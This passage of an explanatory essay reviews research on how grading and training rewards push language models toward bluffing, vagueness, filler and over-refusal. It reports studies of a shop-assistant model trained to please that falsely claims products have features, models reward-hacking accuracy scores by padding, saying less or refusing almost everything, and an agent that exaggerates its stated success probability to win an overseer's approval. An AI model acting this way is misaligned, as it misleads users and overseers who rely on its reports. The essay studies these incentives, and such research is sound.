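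Hong and Henrich trace this change in East Asia to the nineteenth century, when Japan and China encountered Western military technology, recognised its superiority, and then set up Western-style schools. Japan's Meiji government labelled many traditional practices superstitions and banned some of them. In China, the reformer Chen Duxiu declared in 1915 that fortune-telling and feng shui were nonsense because they contradicted science, and the Republic later outlawed rituals and destroyed temples or turned them into schools. On this account, diviners lost their standing mainly because science had succeeded at other things, rather than because anyone had added up the diviners' mistakes. There is little direct evidence of how far the campaigns changed ordinary people's beliefs.

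Rival methods probably mattered more in daily life. Many Yi villagers now prefer modern medicine because it seems to work and because doctors can see inside the body with scans. But local doctors still have to persuade people to come to the hospital first, since some try traditional healing until a condition such as appendicitis has become acute.

Ultrasound is an even clearer rival, because it reveals a baby's sex with almost perfect accuracy. Yet Hong and Zinin found that from 2013 to 2021, Chinese internet users searched for the Qing Palace Table more often than for ultrasound. The table is a chart that predicts a baby's sex from the mother's age and the month of conception. It is no better than a coin toss, but parents can use it when doctors can't give them an answer, because China forbids doctors to tell parents the sex of a fetus, to prevent the abortion of girls.

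## When vagueness pays an adviser

Clients and onlookers did much to keep oracles credible, but advisers also choose what to say based on what they gain by it. Diviners want clients to come back, intelligence analysts want to protect their reputation, and developers adjust a chatbot to raise its score. Simple arithmetic shows when each does best by being specific, being vague or admitting ignorance.

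### Why a test-taker should guess

On an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a student who is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by writing it down and nothing by leaving a blank. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, "I don't know" is never the best response, whatever a model believes about the correct answer. This is because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right.

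Suppose two models know the same things. One admits when it is unsure and never states a falsehood, while the other guesses. The guesser will score higher, so a developer who chooses by score will release it.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an LLM judge rate each response out of ten, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

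A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

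The researchers also tried a simple fix on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%, but its share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Most users would welcome that trade, but a developer trying to raise accuracy has a reason to reject it.

### What a penalty for errors changes

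Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking marks off for errors. If a right answer earns 1 mark, a blank earns 0 and an error loses *L*, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Answering is better than leaving a blank only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants students to answer only when their confidence is above *t* should therefore set the penalty *L* at *t*/(1 − *t*).

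For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A student who is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while a student who is 70% sure loses 0.2.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can take it into account. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the fix, which is worse than a program would score by answering "I don't know" to every question.

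### How a vague answer gets round the penalty

This calculation allows only three results: right, wrong and no answer. The researchers call that a deliberate simplification, and they mention hedging and leaving out details as other ways to signal uncertainty. But hedged or less detailed answers can undo the penalty's effect.

Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthday and replies "later in the year". If the grader marks this correct because nothing in it is false, it scores 1. A model that is 60% sure of the exact date would average 0.6 by giving it if wrong answers score 0, and −0.6 if they score −3. The penalty was supposed to make an unsure model say "I don't know", but that scores 0, so the vague reply is the better choice.

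Full marks for "later in the year" are generous, so the table uses half marks. It shows the average scores of a model that is 60% sure the birthday is 30 September and 90% sure it is in autumn. The strict grader treats any answer less specific than a date as a blank. The lenient grader gives half marks to an incomplete answer that is not false, and never marks "later in the year" as false. Both graders ignore any probability given with a date.

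| Answer | Strict, no penalty | Strict, errors cost 3 | Lenient, no penalty | Lenient, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific: "30 September" | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Coarse: "in autumn" | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Vague: "later in the year" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability: "a 60% chance that it's 30 September" | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Abstention: "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

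With the lenient grader and no penalty, the model does best by giving the date. With a 3-point penalty for errors, it does best by being vague, even though the grader gives vague answers the same credit as before. In general, if a safe vague answer scores *c*, a specific answer beats it only when *p* is greater than (*c* + *L*)/(1 + *L*). With half marks for vagueness, the penalty raises that threshold from 50% to 87.5%. With full marks, the threshold is 100%, so a specific answer that might be wrong always has a lower expected score.

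The vague reply also scores higher than "in autumn" in both lenient columns, because "in autumn" could be wrong. A grader who gives half marks to encourage honest, less detailed answers therefore rewards the emptiest one most. The answer with a stated probability scores the same as the bare date. Being honest about confidence improves an adviser's score only if the grader uses the probability, as proper scoring rules do.

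Kalai and colleagues say a model should give the most useful response that it is confident enough in. That would favour "in autumn" over "later in the year", but their score doesn't measure usefulness.

An answer key for dates would reject both replies, so the problem arises mainly when a person or an LLM judge has to assess free text. Such judges can also be lenient about clear errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted clinically meaningful errors into medical answers, and the most common result was no change in score. Vagueness is less attractive when a judge overlooks specific errors, because those errors then bring no penalty.

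### Advisers who want a different outcome

Advisers may also leave out detail because their interests differ from the client's. Suppose a financial adviser knows what share of your savings you should put into a fund. As far as you know, any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be right. Because of a commission, the adviser wants you to invest 10 percentage points more than is best for you.

If you trusted exact figures, an adviser who knew the right figure was 50% would say 60%. You know about the commission, so you would subtract 10 points. The adviser would then add more, and you would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

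A coarse message can still be honest. Imagine an adviser who tells you only whether the right share to invest is above or below 30%, and you choose the middle of that range, which is 15% or 65%. If the adviser knows that 20% is right, they would like you to invest 30%. 15% is closer to that than 65%, so the adviser has no reason to lie. If 40% is right, the adviser would like 50%, and the honest message leads you to 65%, which is closer than 15%. The boundary has to be at 30% because an adviser who knows that exactly 30% is right would like 40%, which is equally far from both your choices.

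Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions such an adviser always, in effect, tells the client only the range in which the truth lies. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof but confirmed the theorem. In the savings example, an adviser who wanted only 2 extra points could use up to five ranges, while one who wanted 25 or more could tell you nothing you should believe.

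These messages are coarse rather than vague, since both sides know where the boundary is. The model also assumes that the adviser loses nothing by sending a message and that nobody punishes the adviser later, so the adviser has a reason to withhold detail that is unrelated to the fear of being proved wrong.

### Advisers who want to look competent

Even an adviser with no stake in the decision may hide information out of concern for their reputation. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analyse this in *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006). In their model, an expert wants to seem well informed, and people judge the expert by comparing the forecast with what happens.

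Suppose it rains on 90% of days in the wet season, and a forecaster notices a sign that appears before 70% of dry days and 30% of rainy ones. After the sign, the chance of rain is still 79%. A forecaster who only wants to be right will predict rain with or without the sign, so listeners never learn about it, even though it doubled the chance of a dry day. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts in this position can generally convey only part of what they know.

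In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein used a similar idea to explain why managers copy each other. Well-informed managers tend to receive the same evidence, so a manager who agrees with others looks competent, and one who fails along with everyone else can blame bad luck.

In both models, the adviser plays it safe by staying close to the consensus, not by being vague. Some rewards instead push advisers away from the consensus. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) points out that entrants in a forecasting competition have a reason to make extreme forecasts when only the winner is paid.

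Kent thought that American intelligence analysts who faced a difficult estimate looked for an expression that sounded definite but freed them from responsibility, such as "serious possibility." His chart of probability words would have removed that protection.

Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements, including the chart, "did not prevail", according to the CIA editors' introduction to his essay. Self-protection was probably not the only reason. Kent's opponents, whom he called "poets" as opposed to "mathematicians", thought that exact odds implied more precision than the evidence allowed.

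Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. The idea of tying such expressions to numbers returned decades later, when the National Intelligence Council began including in its estimates a key that translated words such as "probably" into percentage ranges.

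### Do clients punish uncertainty?

Advisers might avoid saying plainly that they are uncertain because they expect clients to think less of them for it. Gaertig's dissertation, *(when) Do Consumers Prefer Uncertainty?*, describes a widespread belief that people reward advisers who offer certainty, even about events nobody can be certain of.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested that belief in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as a sports result, made their own forecast and then rated the advice. In others they chose between two advisers.

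Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event "more likely" than another. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was a confident-seeming adviser who added "probably". When participants chose directly between advisers, most preferred the one who expressed uncertainty.

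In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had advisers put a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true figure, around a numerical estimate. In all but one study, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when the adviser gave an interval, although not every difference was statistically significant.

Participants accepted kinds of uncertainty that still gave them information. A range has definite ends, a percentage can go into a calibration record, and "more likely", when there are two possible outcomes, commits an adviser to a probability above 50%. The results are good news for calibrated advisers, who can be honest about uncertainty without losing clients. But they don't show that clients would be equally happy with "the team should have a decent season", or that advisers benefit from being vague.

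An adviser who wrongly expects to lose clients by admitting uncertainty may still pretend to be certain. Others say nothing, and *When advisors do not know what is best for advisees* (2024) reports that uncertainty discourages people from giving advice. Most benchmarks encourage AI models to answer even when uncertain, because they score a non-answer as wrong.

### When confidence earns freedom to act

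Some clients act only on confident advice, which gives an adviser a reason to exaggerate. Lovén and colleagues analyse an AI agent that proposes an action and states its probability of success. An overseer approves the action if the stated probability reaches a threshold. The agent is rewarded both for stating accurate probabilities and for getting its actions approved.

The Brier score measures the agent's accuracy. Reporting *r* when the true probability is *p* adds (*r* − *p*)² to the expected penalty. Suppose the threshold for approval is 80% and the agent's real chance of success is 60%. Claiming 80% adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected penalty, so the agent does best to exaggerate if approval is worth more than 0.04. It will claim exactly 80%, because a higher figure would increase the penalty with no added benefit.

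Their "trilemma" is that no agent can always choose the most rewarding action, always report its true chance of success and always get approval. This assumes that the scoring rule is proper and that, on some tasks, the most rewarding action's chance of success is below the threshold for approval. The result follows almost immediately from the second assumption, because an honest report on such a task won't get approval. The agent can achieve any two of the three by asking for permission, exaggerating, or choosing a safer but less useful action (if there is one).

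The theorem defines calibration strictly, requiring the right probability on every task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 95% chance of success and the other half have a 65% chance. If the agent says "80%" every time, it will look perfectly calibrated over the long run, like the adviser who gives every harvest a 30% chance of failing. But the overseer will approve every action, including the half with a 65% chance, which they wanted to stop.

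Exaggeration doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Suppose approval is worth 0.04 on every task and the overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 60% chance of success. Approving only claims of at least 80% achieves this, because agents below 60% would lose more by exaggerating that much than they would gain from approval, while agents at 60% or above will claim at least 80%. To set the threshold, the overseer has to know how much the agent gains from approval. If approval is worth more than 0.16, even requiring a claim of 100% won't keep out all the agents below 60%. Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate critic with nothing to gain from approval state the probability instead.

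They also ran an experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 100 tasks. The model's stated confidence figures were unusable, so they calculated a confidence score for each answer from the probabilities the model had given to its words. They generated 32 answers to each task and kept the one that scored best on a combined reward for accurate confidence and for clearing the threshold. Compared with rewarding accurate confidence alone, adding a large bonus for clearing the threshold raised the average Brier penalty by 41%, and on the harder tasks the chosen answers' confidence scores bunched just above the threshold. But the researchers chose among the model's outputs using the correct answers, and did not train the model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to exaggerate by itself.

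### When vagueness is the best policy

An adviser does best by being vague when people punish errors, don't reward detail and seldom check outcomes. If errors aren't punished, a guess is at least as good as a vague answer, which is why the usual benchmarks encourage bluffing. If only detailed answers get credit, as with a strict answer key, a vague reply scores no better than "I don't know".

An adviser needs vagueness only if people notice at least some errors, because if nobody checked, a specific false answer would be as safe as a vague true one. Suppose a client pays 10 for any answer and checks one in ten, and the adviser loses 20 when a check shows that a specific answer was wrong. An adviser who is right 70% of the time then loses an average of 0.6 per specific answer, so being vague earns slightly more. If the client paid 1 more for specific answers, being specific would earn more.

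Checking every answer would raise the average loss to 6, and each success would have to earn the adviser more than 8.6 to offset it. So extra checking encourages specific answers only if people reward successes as well as punish failures. Such rewards are unlikely when checks are rare, because a client who keeps no record can't tell an adviser whose details are usually right from one who has been lucky.

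The Zande poison oracle did not meet the first of these conditions. When it contradicted itself, people blamed witches or a broken taboo, so a clear verdict put the oracle's reputation at little risk. A developer who trains a chatbot with judges that penalise visible errors but accept generalities rewards vagueness much more than the Azande did.

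## What training and automatic grading do to a model's wording

Researchers have tested some of these incentives by changing what a model is rewarded for. A model rewarded for pleasing customers began to make confident claims it had no basis for. Models rewarded for accuracy alone tended to say less, or to pad their answers with true statements nobody had asked for.

### A shop assistant trained to please

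*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a virtual shop assistant. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without caring whether it is true.

A customer sees only the prices of three products and asks which one has a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The assistant has a list of each product's features, but some information is missing. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers wrote three versions of the cheapest product's entry. One listed the feature as present, one listed it as absent, and one left it out.

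They ran these scenarios on Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. When the list had no information about the feature, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the product was listed as lacking the feature, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. In one example, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, and the entry for the cheapest microwave was blank. The original model pointed this out. The trained model said that all three microwaves had the button and recommended the cheapest.

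The customer could see only the prices, so a false "yes" carried no penalty for the assistant and pleased the customer more than "I don't know". More than 80% of the trained model's answers got the top satisfaction rating.

Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B gave similar results, but both are small, old models, far less capable than today's chatbots. The percentages therefore can't be applied to current products, although rewarding a larger model for immediate satisfaction would create the same incentive.

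### Measuring indifference to the truth

The training might have confused the model about the products, or it might have stopped the model from reporting what it knew. To find out which, Liang and colleagues also asked the model a multiple-choice question about each feature and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then compared its beliefs with its claims to customers, using a Bullshit Index:

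Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief when it claims "yes", μ₀ is its average belief when it claims "no", σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and *q* is the share of claims that are "yes". The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to five features and a 10% probability to five others. If it claims only the first five, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims three of the other five, μ₁ falls to 0.6 while μ₀ stays at 0.1, so *r* is 0.5 and the index is 0.5. A model that reversed every answer would also score 0, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on its beliefs. An index of 1 means the claims have no linear relationship with the beliefs.

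The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about it. However, the measure of belief is rough, and the index treats every claim as a "yes" or a "no", so it can't show how often a model avoids taking a position.

### Weasel words

Liang and colleagues used an LLM judge to check the shop assistant's answers for four kinds of bullshit. All four became more common after training.

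| Kind | Meaning | Increase after training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, persuasive language with no useful content | 39.8% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers or unnamed authorities that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by leaving something out | 57.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | 55.6% |

Weasel words, the kind closest to an oracle's supposed vagueness, increased the least. Before training, customers made slightly worse purchases when the assistant used them. After training, that harm was no longer measurable, but paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, became nearly twice as harmful.

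On political questions, weasel words were the most common of the four kinds in all five models the researchers tested, all from 2024. On prompts about political opinions, the share of answers containing them ranged from 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83% for GPT-4o-mini. These were finished models, so the comparison can't show that training caused the weasel words. In a separate before-and-after test on political questions, RLHF increased Llama-3-8B's use of them by about 9.8%.

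Probably not all of this deserves to be called bullshit. The judge's instructions listed "some", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, so a model could be marked down for using "might" to express real uncertainty. A developer may also want a chatbot to avoid taking sides on a contested political question.

People found weasel words hard to identify too. Ten people judged each of 30 answers, and their agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the other three kinds it was between 0.11 and 0.18. The LLM judge matched the majority's label for weasel words 83% of the time, but that is easy when most answers get the same label. These results are therefore less reliable than those about missing product features, which the researchers could check against a list.

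### Graders that mark down "I'm not sure"

People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, so in RLHF developers usually train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer. If the reward model scores honest hedges too low, the chatbot will learn to leave them out.

LLM judges showed a bias against hedged answers early on. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions and asked five models whether the answers were correct. The judges had a reference answer, so the phrases should have made no difference. On one set of correct answers, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% without the hedge and only 73.7% with it. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more answers with the hedge than without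 it.

Human judges given the same kind of task were right 87.3% of the time when the answers had no hedges and 87.0% when they did. In another test, Llama-3-70B chose a stronger GPT model's answers over a weaker one's 58.6% of the time, but 22.8% when the stronger model's answers contained hedges.

Newer graders have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them among the best available at the time. They argue that a good grader should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Instead, all five favoured plain wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

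*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the bias to the people whose ratings reward models learn from. It cites evidence that these raters are biased against expressions of uncertainty and miss more errors when an answer sounds assertive. This evidence doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the human judges in that study had a reference answer and only had to decide whether a reply was correct. It also fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure".

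Fein and colleagues found a fairly simple way to reduce the bias. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain versions of the same answers, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction **p**. For each new answer with activations **h**, they subtracted (**p**·**h**)**p**, the part of **h** that lay along **p**, and calculated the reward from what remained.

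After this correction, each reward model scored plain answers higher on questions where it had ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, and hedged answers higher on the rest. This is much closer to rewarding calibration. But the scores depend on the reward model's accuracy rather than the chatbot's, so a chatbot could still score higher by sounding sure of a correct answer that it had only guessed.

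In September 2026, *BiasReducer* still listed hedging, along with length and flattery, among the biases to test for in reward models. Released chatbots also often fail to hedge when they should. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

### Graders that like generalities

A grader that penalizes "I'm not sure" may still reward vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them vaguer. In one example, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that exercise helps with weight, supports health and enhances well-being.

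The researchers used 100 test questions, mostly about language-processing research, where a good answer needs detail. Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges compared each pair of answers. Both kinds of automatic grader chose the vague answer more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The researchers suggest that vague statements are harder to falsify, so they may have been penalised less in the ratings used to train graders.

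Retraining reward models on extra pairs that marked the vaguer answer as worse reduced their bias toward vague answers. The same method reduced their biases toward length, list formatting, jargon and flattery. Average disagreement with people across all five biases fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Together, the two biases favour answers that sound confident but contain little information. For example, "Exercise supports health" has no hedge for a grader to mark down and no detail that could easily turn out to be wrong. This is a prediction based on how the graders score answers, and researchers have not shown it by training a chatbot on both biases.

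### When only accuracy counts

An obvious remedy is to reward accuracy instead of approval. For long answers, researchers usually have a language model split the text into claims and check each one against a source. The answer's precision is the share of claims that the source supports. A model can raise its precision by knowing more or by making fewer claims.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer 1 point if every claim was correct and 0 if any was wrong. They subtracted up to 0.2 for too little information and another 0.2 for formatting errors.

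Suppose each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right. An answer with 20 claims then has a 36% chance of earning the point, while an answer with one claim has a 95% chance. Even after losing the full 0.2 for being uninformative, the one-claim answer averages 0.75, about twice the detailed answer's average.

In one version of the training, the small model Qwen3-4B went from making 16.6 claims per biography to 8.0, and the share that were correct rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. The share of answers with no errors rose from 5% to 44%, but the scoring counted refusals as error-free, and the trained model refused about 30% of these questions. Wang and colleagues describe overly brief or uninformative answers as a common form of reward hacking, which means raising a training score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

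The researchers tried two replacements for the penalty on uninformative answers. One gave a bonus when an LLM judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's, but it did little to increase the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the originals contained so many errors. The other compared the number of claims with the number in the original answer. This produced longer answers, but they were the least accurate.

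For short questions, the same researchers gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for an error. Under this scoring, a model should refuse when its chance of being right is below 10%, by the same arithmetic that Kalai and colleagues applied to exams. Qwen3-4B mainly learned when to refuse. Its wrong answers on the SimpleQA test fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

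Even that caution could depend on the prompt. In another experiment, half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model identified none of the unanswerable questions.

### True statements that miss the point

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tried to prevent short answers by rewarding detail and relevance as well as precision. Their full reward was:

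*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

*T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* is the number that a web search supports. *W* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The researchers choose λ and μ to set the weight given to detail and relevance.

The "+ 1" prevents division by zero, but it also favors longer answers. An answer with a single true claim scores 1/2, while one with 20 claims, all true, scores 20/21. Padding an answer with easy facts also raises its score. An answer with 5 true claims out of 10 scores 5/11, or 0.45. With 20 undisputed but irrelevant facts added, it scores 25/31, or 0.81.

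In an early experiment, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with different parts of the reward. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Preferred to original |
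|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision but the least preferred answers. The researchers found that the model was adding general statements that were true but less relevant. Rewarding relevance as well largely solved this, until they gave detail ten times as much weight. However, no people checked the results, and the relevance reward relied on an LLM judge, the kind of grader that Bharadwaj and colleagues found favors generalities too much.

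### A second attempt at five methods

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues'. None of the retrained models was substantially more factual than the original on their shared tests.

A claim counted as filler if it was true but didn't address the question. For every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained filler. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then added that garden designers consider climate and soil. The precision part of Chen and colleagues' reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. If the answer had ended after the admission, it would have contained no checkable claims and scored 0.

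The reward favors filler, but the results don't show that training on it caused the filler. The untrained model averaged 1.4 filler claims per biography, compared with 1.1 after training with Chen and colleagues' method. On more general questions, the average rose from 4.0 to 4.4. The filler label is also uncertain, because two of the researchers checked a sample and confirmed only 55% of the claims that the automatic grader had labeled irrelevant.

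In this reproduction, adding the relevance reward made no measurable difference. But Amatya and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long as Chen and colleagues and adjusted far fewer of the model's parameters, so Chen and colleagues' results remain the better evidence about what longer training does.

Two of the other methods produced evasion instead of filler. One, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error. A model with probability *p* of being right averages 3*p* − 1 points by answering, so it should refuse whenever *p* is below two-thirds. In four training runs, the model came to refuse about 97% or more of the questions. In a fifth run with the same reward, it refused only 0.2%, after the researchers had first trained it on worked examples and then adjusted it in smaller steps.

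The released version of KnowRL refused to answer 93% of 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that figure leaves out refusals.

The other method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision but averaged only 0.4 true claims per biography. The answers had already shrunk when the model learned from short example answers, before training with the reward began, so the reward probably didn't cause the change.

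### Which rewards produce which distortions

The table leaves out FAITH for that reason. Where researchers tested only the grader, it gives the distortion that the grader's scores would encourage.

| What earns a high score | Easy way to get it | Distortion | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate customer satisfaction (Liang and colleagues) | Say that the product has the feature | False confidence | No remedy tested |
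| A reward model that dislikes hedges (Fein and colleagues) | Leave out "I'm not sure" | False confidence, expected | Removing the hedge direction from its activations |
| A grader that likes generalities (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Replace details with broad statements | Evasion, expected | Training pairs that mark vague answers as worse |
| An answer with no false claims (Wang and colleagues) | Make fewer claims or refuse | Evasion | Rewarding the number of claims, at a cost in accuracy |
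| Refusing unless probably right (KnowRL, in Amatya and colleagues) | Refuse almost everything | Evasion | Worked examples and smaller training steps |
| Precision, with or without detail (Chen and colleagues) | Add true but irrelevant claims | Filler | Rewarding relevance |

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias at a time redirects the pressure of training elsewhere. Fein and colleagues found a clear case of overcorrection. An older reward model favoured long answers, so the developers of newer ones chose training data to remove that preference. Several of the newer models then scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Fein and colleagues' own correction for hedging also made reward models favour uncertain wording more in general, so a developer who uses it would need to check that the chatbot hasn't started hedging on things it knows.

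## How current models answer when they are unsure

Developers train released models on many rewards at once, so experiments with a single reward can't show which habit is most common in those models. Tests of released models suggest that they usually bluff when they are unsure about a factual question, although the best models now differ widely in how often they do.

### Questions with a piece missing

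*Wrong with Confidence* took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that left out the person or thing it was about. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Some of the shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer, but the sensible reply to a question like this is to ask which chief. The paper tested both versions on five models with downloadable weights: Gemma 3, Gemma 4, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super.

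The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. The figure hardly varied between models. The rest of the time they guessed, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% of answers to the full questions.

Only 27 of the 471 guesses mentioned that something was missing or named what the model had assumed. Someone who forgot to name the chief would usually get the name of a tribe, with no sign that the model had picked a chief for them. Croesus had the ambiguous words in front of him and could have asked which empire the god meant, but here the ambiguity was in the user's question and was usually not visible in the answer.

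### How much a hedge tells you

The models hedged more when they were wrong. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its wrong answers, about twice Gemma 3's share. But wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges only slightly more often than wrong answers to complete ones (27.3% against 22.3%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

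The researchers used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the wording separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is worded more doubtfully than a randomly chosen right one, counting a tie as half. A score of 1 would mean that every wrong answer was worded more doubtfully than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

If we look only at whether an answer contains a hedge, then in pairs of one wrong and one right answer, just the wrong one has a hedge about 22% of the time, and just the right one about 8%. The other 70% are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 22% + 35% = 57%, or an AUROC of 0.57. The study's three-step scale, which also separated words like "definitely" from plain statements, gave 0.56.

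Hedges are worth noticing but come too rarely to rely on. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40%. A user who ignored every hedged answer would cut the error rate only from 44% to 40%, and would lose one in nine of the right answers.

The test conditions probably made the models look worse than they are in ordinary use. The researchers told the models to be concise and either turned off their step-by-step reasoning or set it to the minimum. Thirty-four of the questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to trick models, and 14 others referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Leaving out those 14 lowers the error rates to 34.1% for full questions and 48.8% for incomplete ones. The researchers also didn't count "likely" and "generally" as hedges, so some of the 75.3% of wrong answers they classed as unhedged did express doubt.

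Practically all of the 33.7% figure for clarification comes from a correction to the grading. Two of the researchers graded the replies and agreed closely with each other, but both had marked most requests for clarification as wrong answers. They went back over 468 replies with the help of an AI assistant and relabelled 247 as abstentions, 238 of which were replies to incomplete questions. The correction was surely right, since "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" is not a false statement about a team. The original grading shows how easily careful human graders can penalise a model for asking for clarification.

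### Does each hedge have a meaning of its own?

A model could use hedges consistently even if people misread them. If "perhaps" always meant 80% confidence, a user who knew this could translate it, much as readers of intelligence reports could have used Kent's chart. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions.

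The researchers estimated a model's confidence by asking it the same question repeatedly. If a model writes "It's probably Lyon" and eight of ten further answers are compatible with Lyon, its confidence in that sentence is 80%. They averaged this figure over every sentence containing "probably" to find how much confidence the word conveys when that model uses it on that set of questions. This method measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as fully confident.

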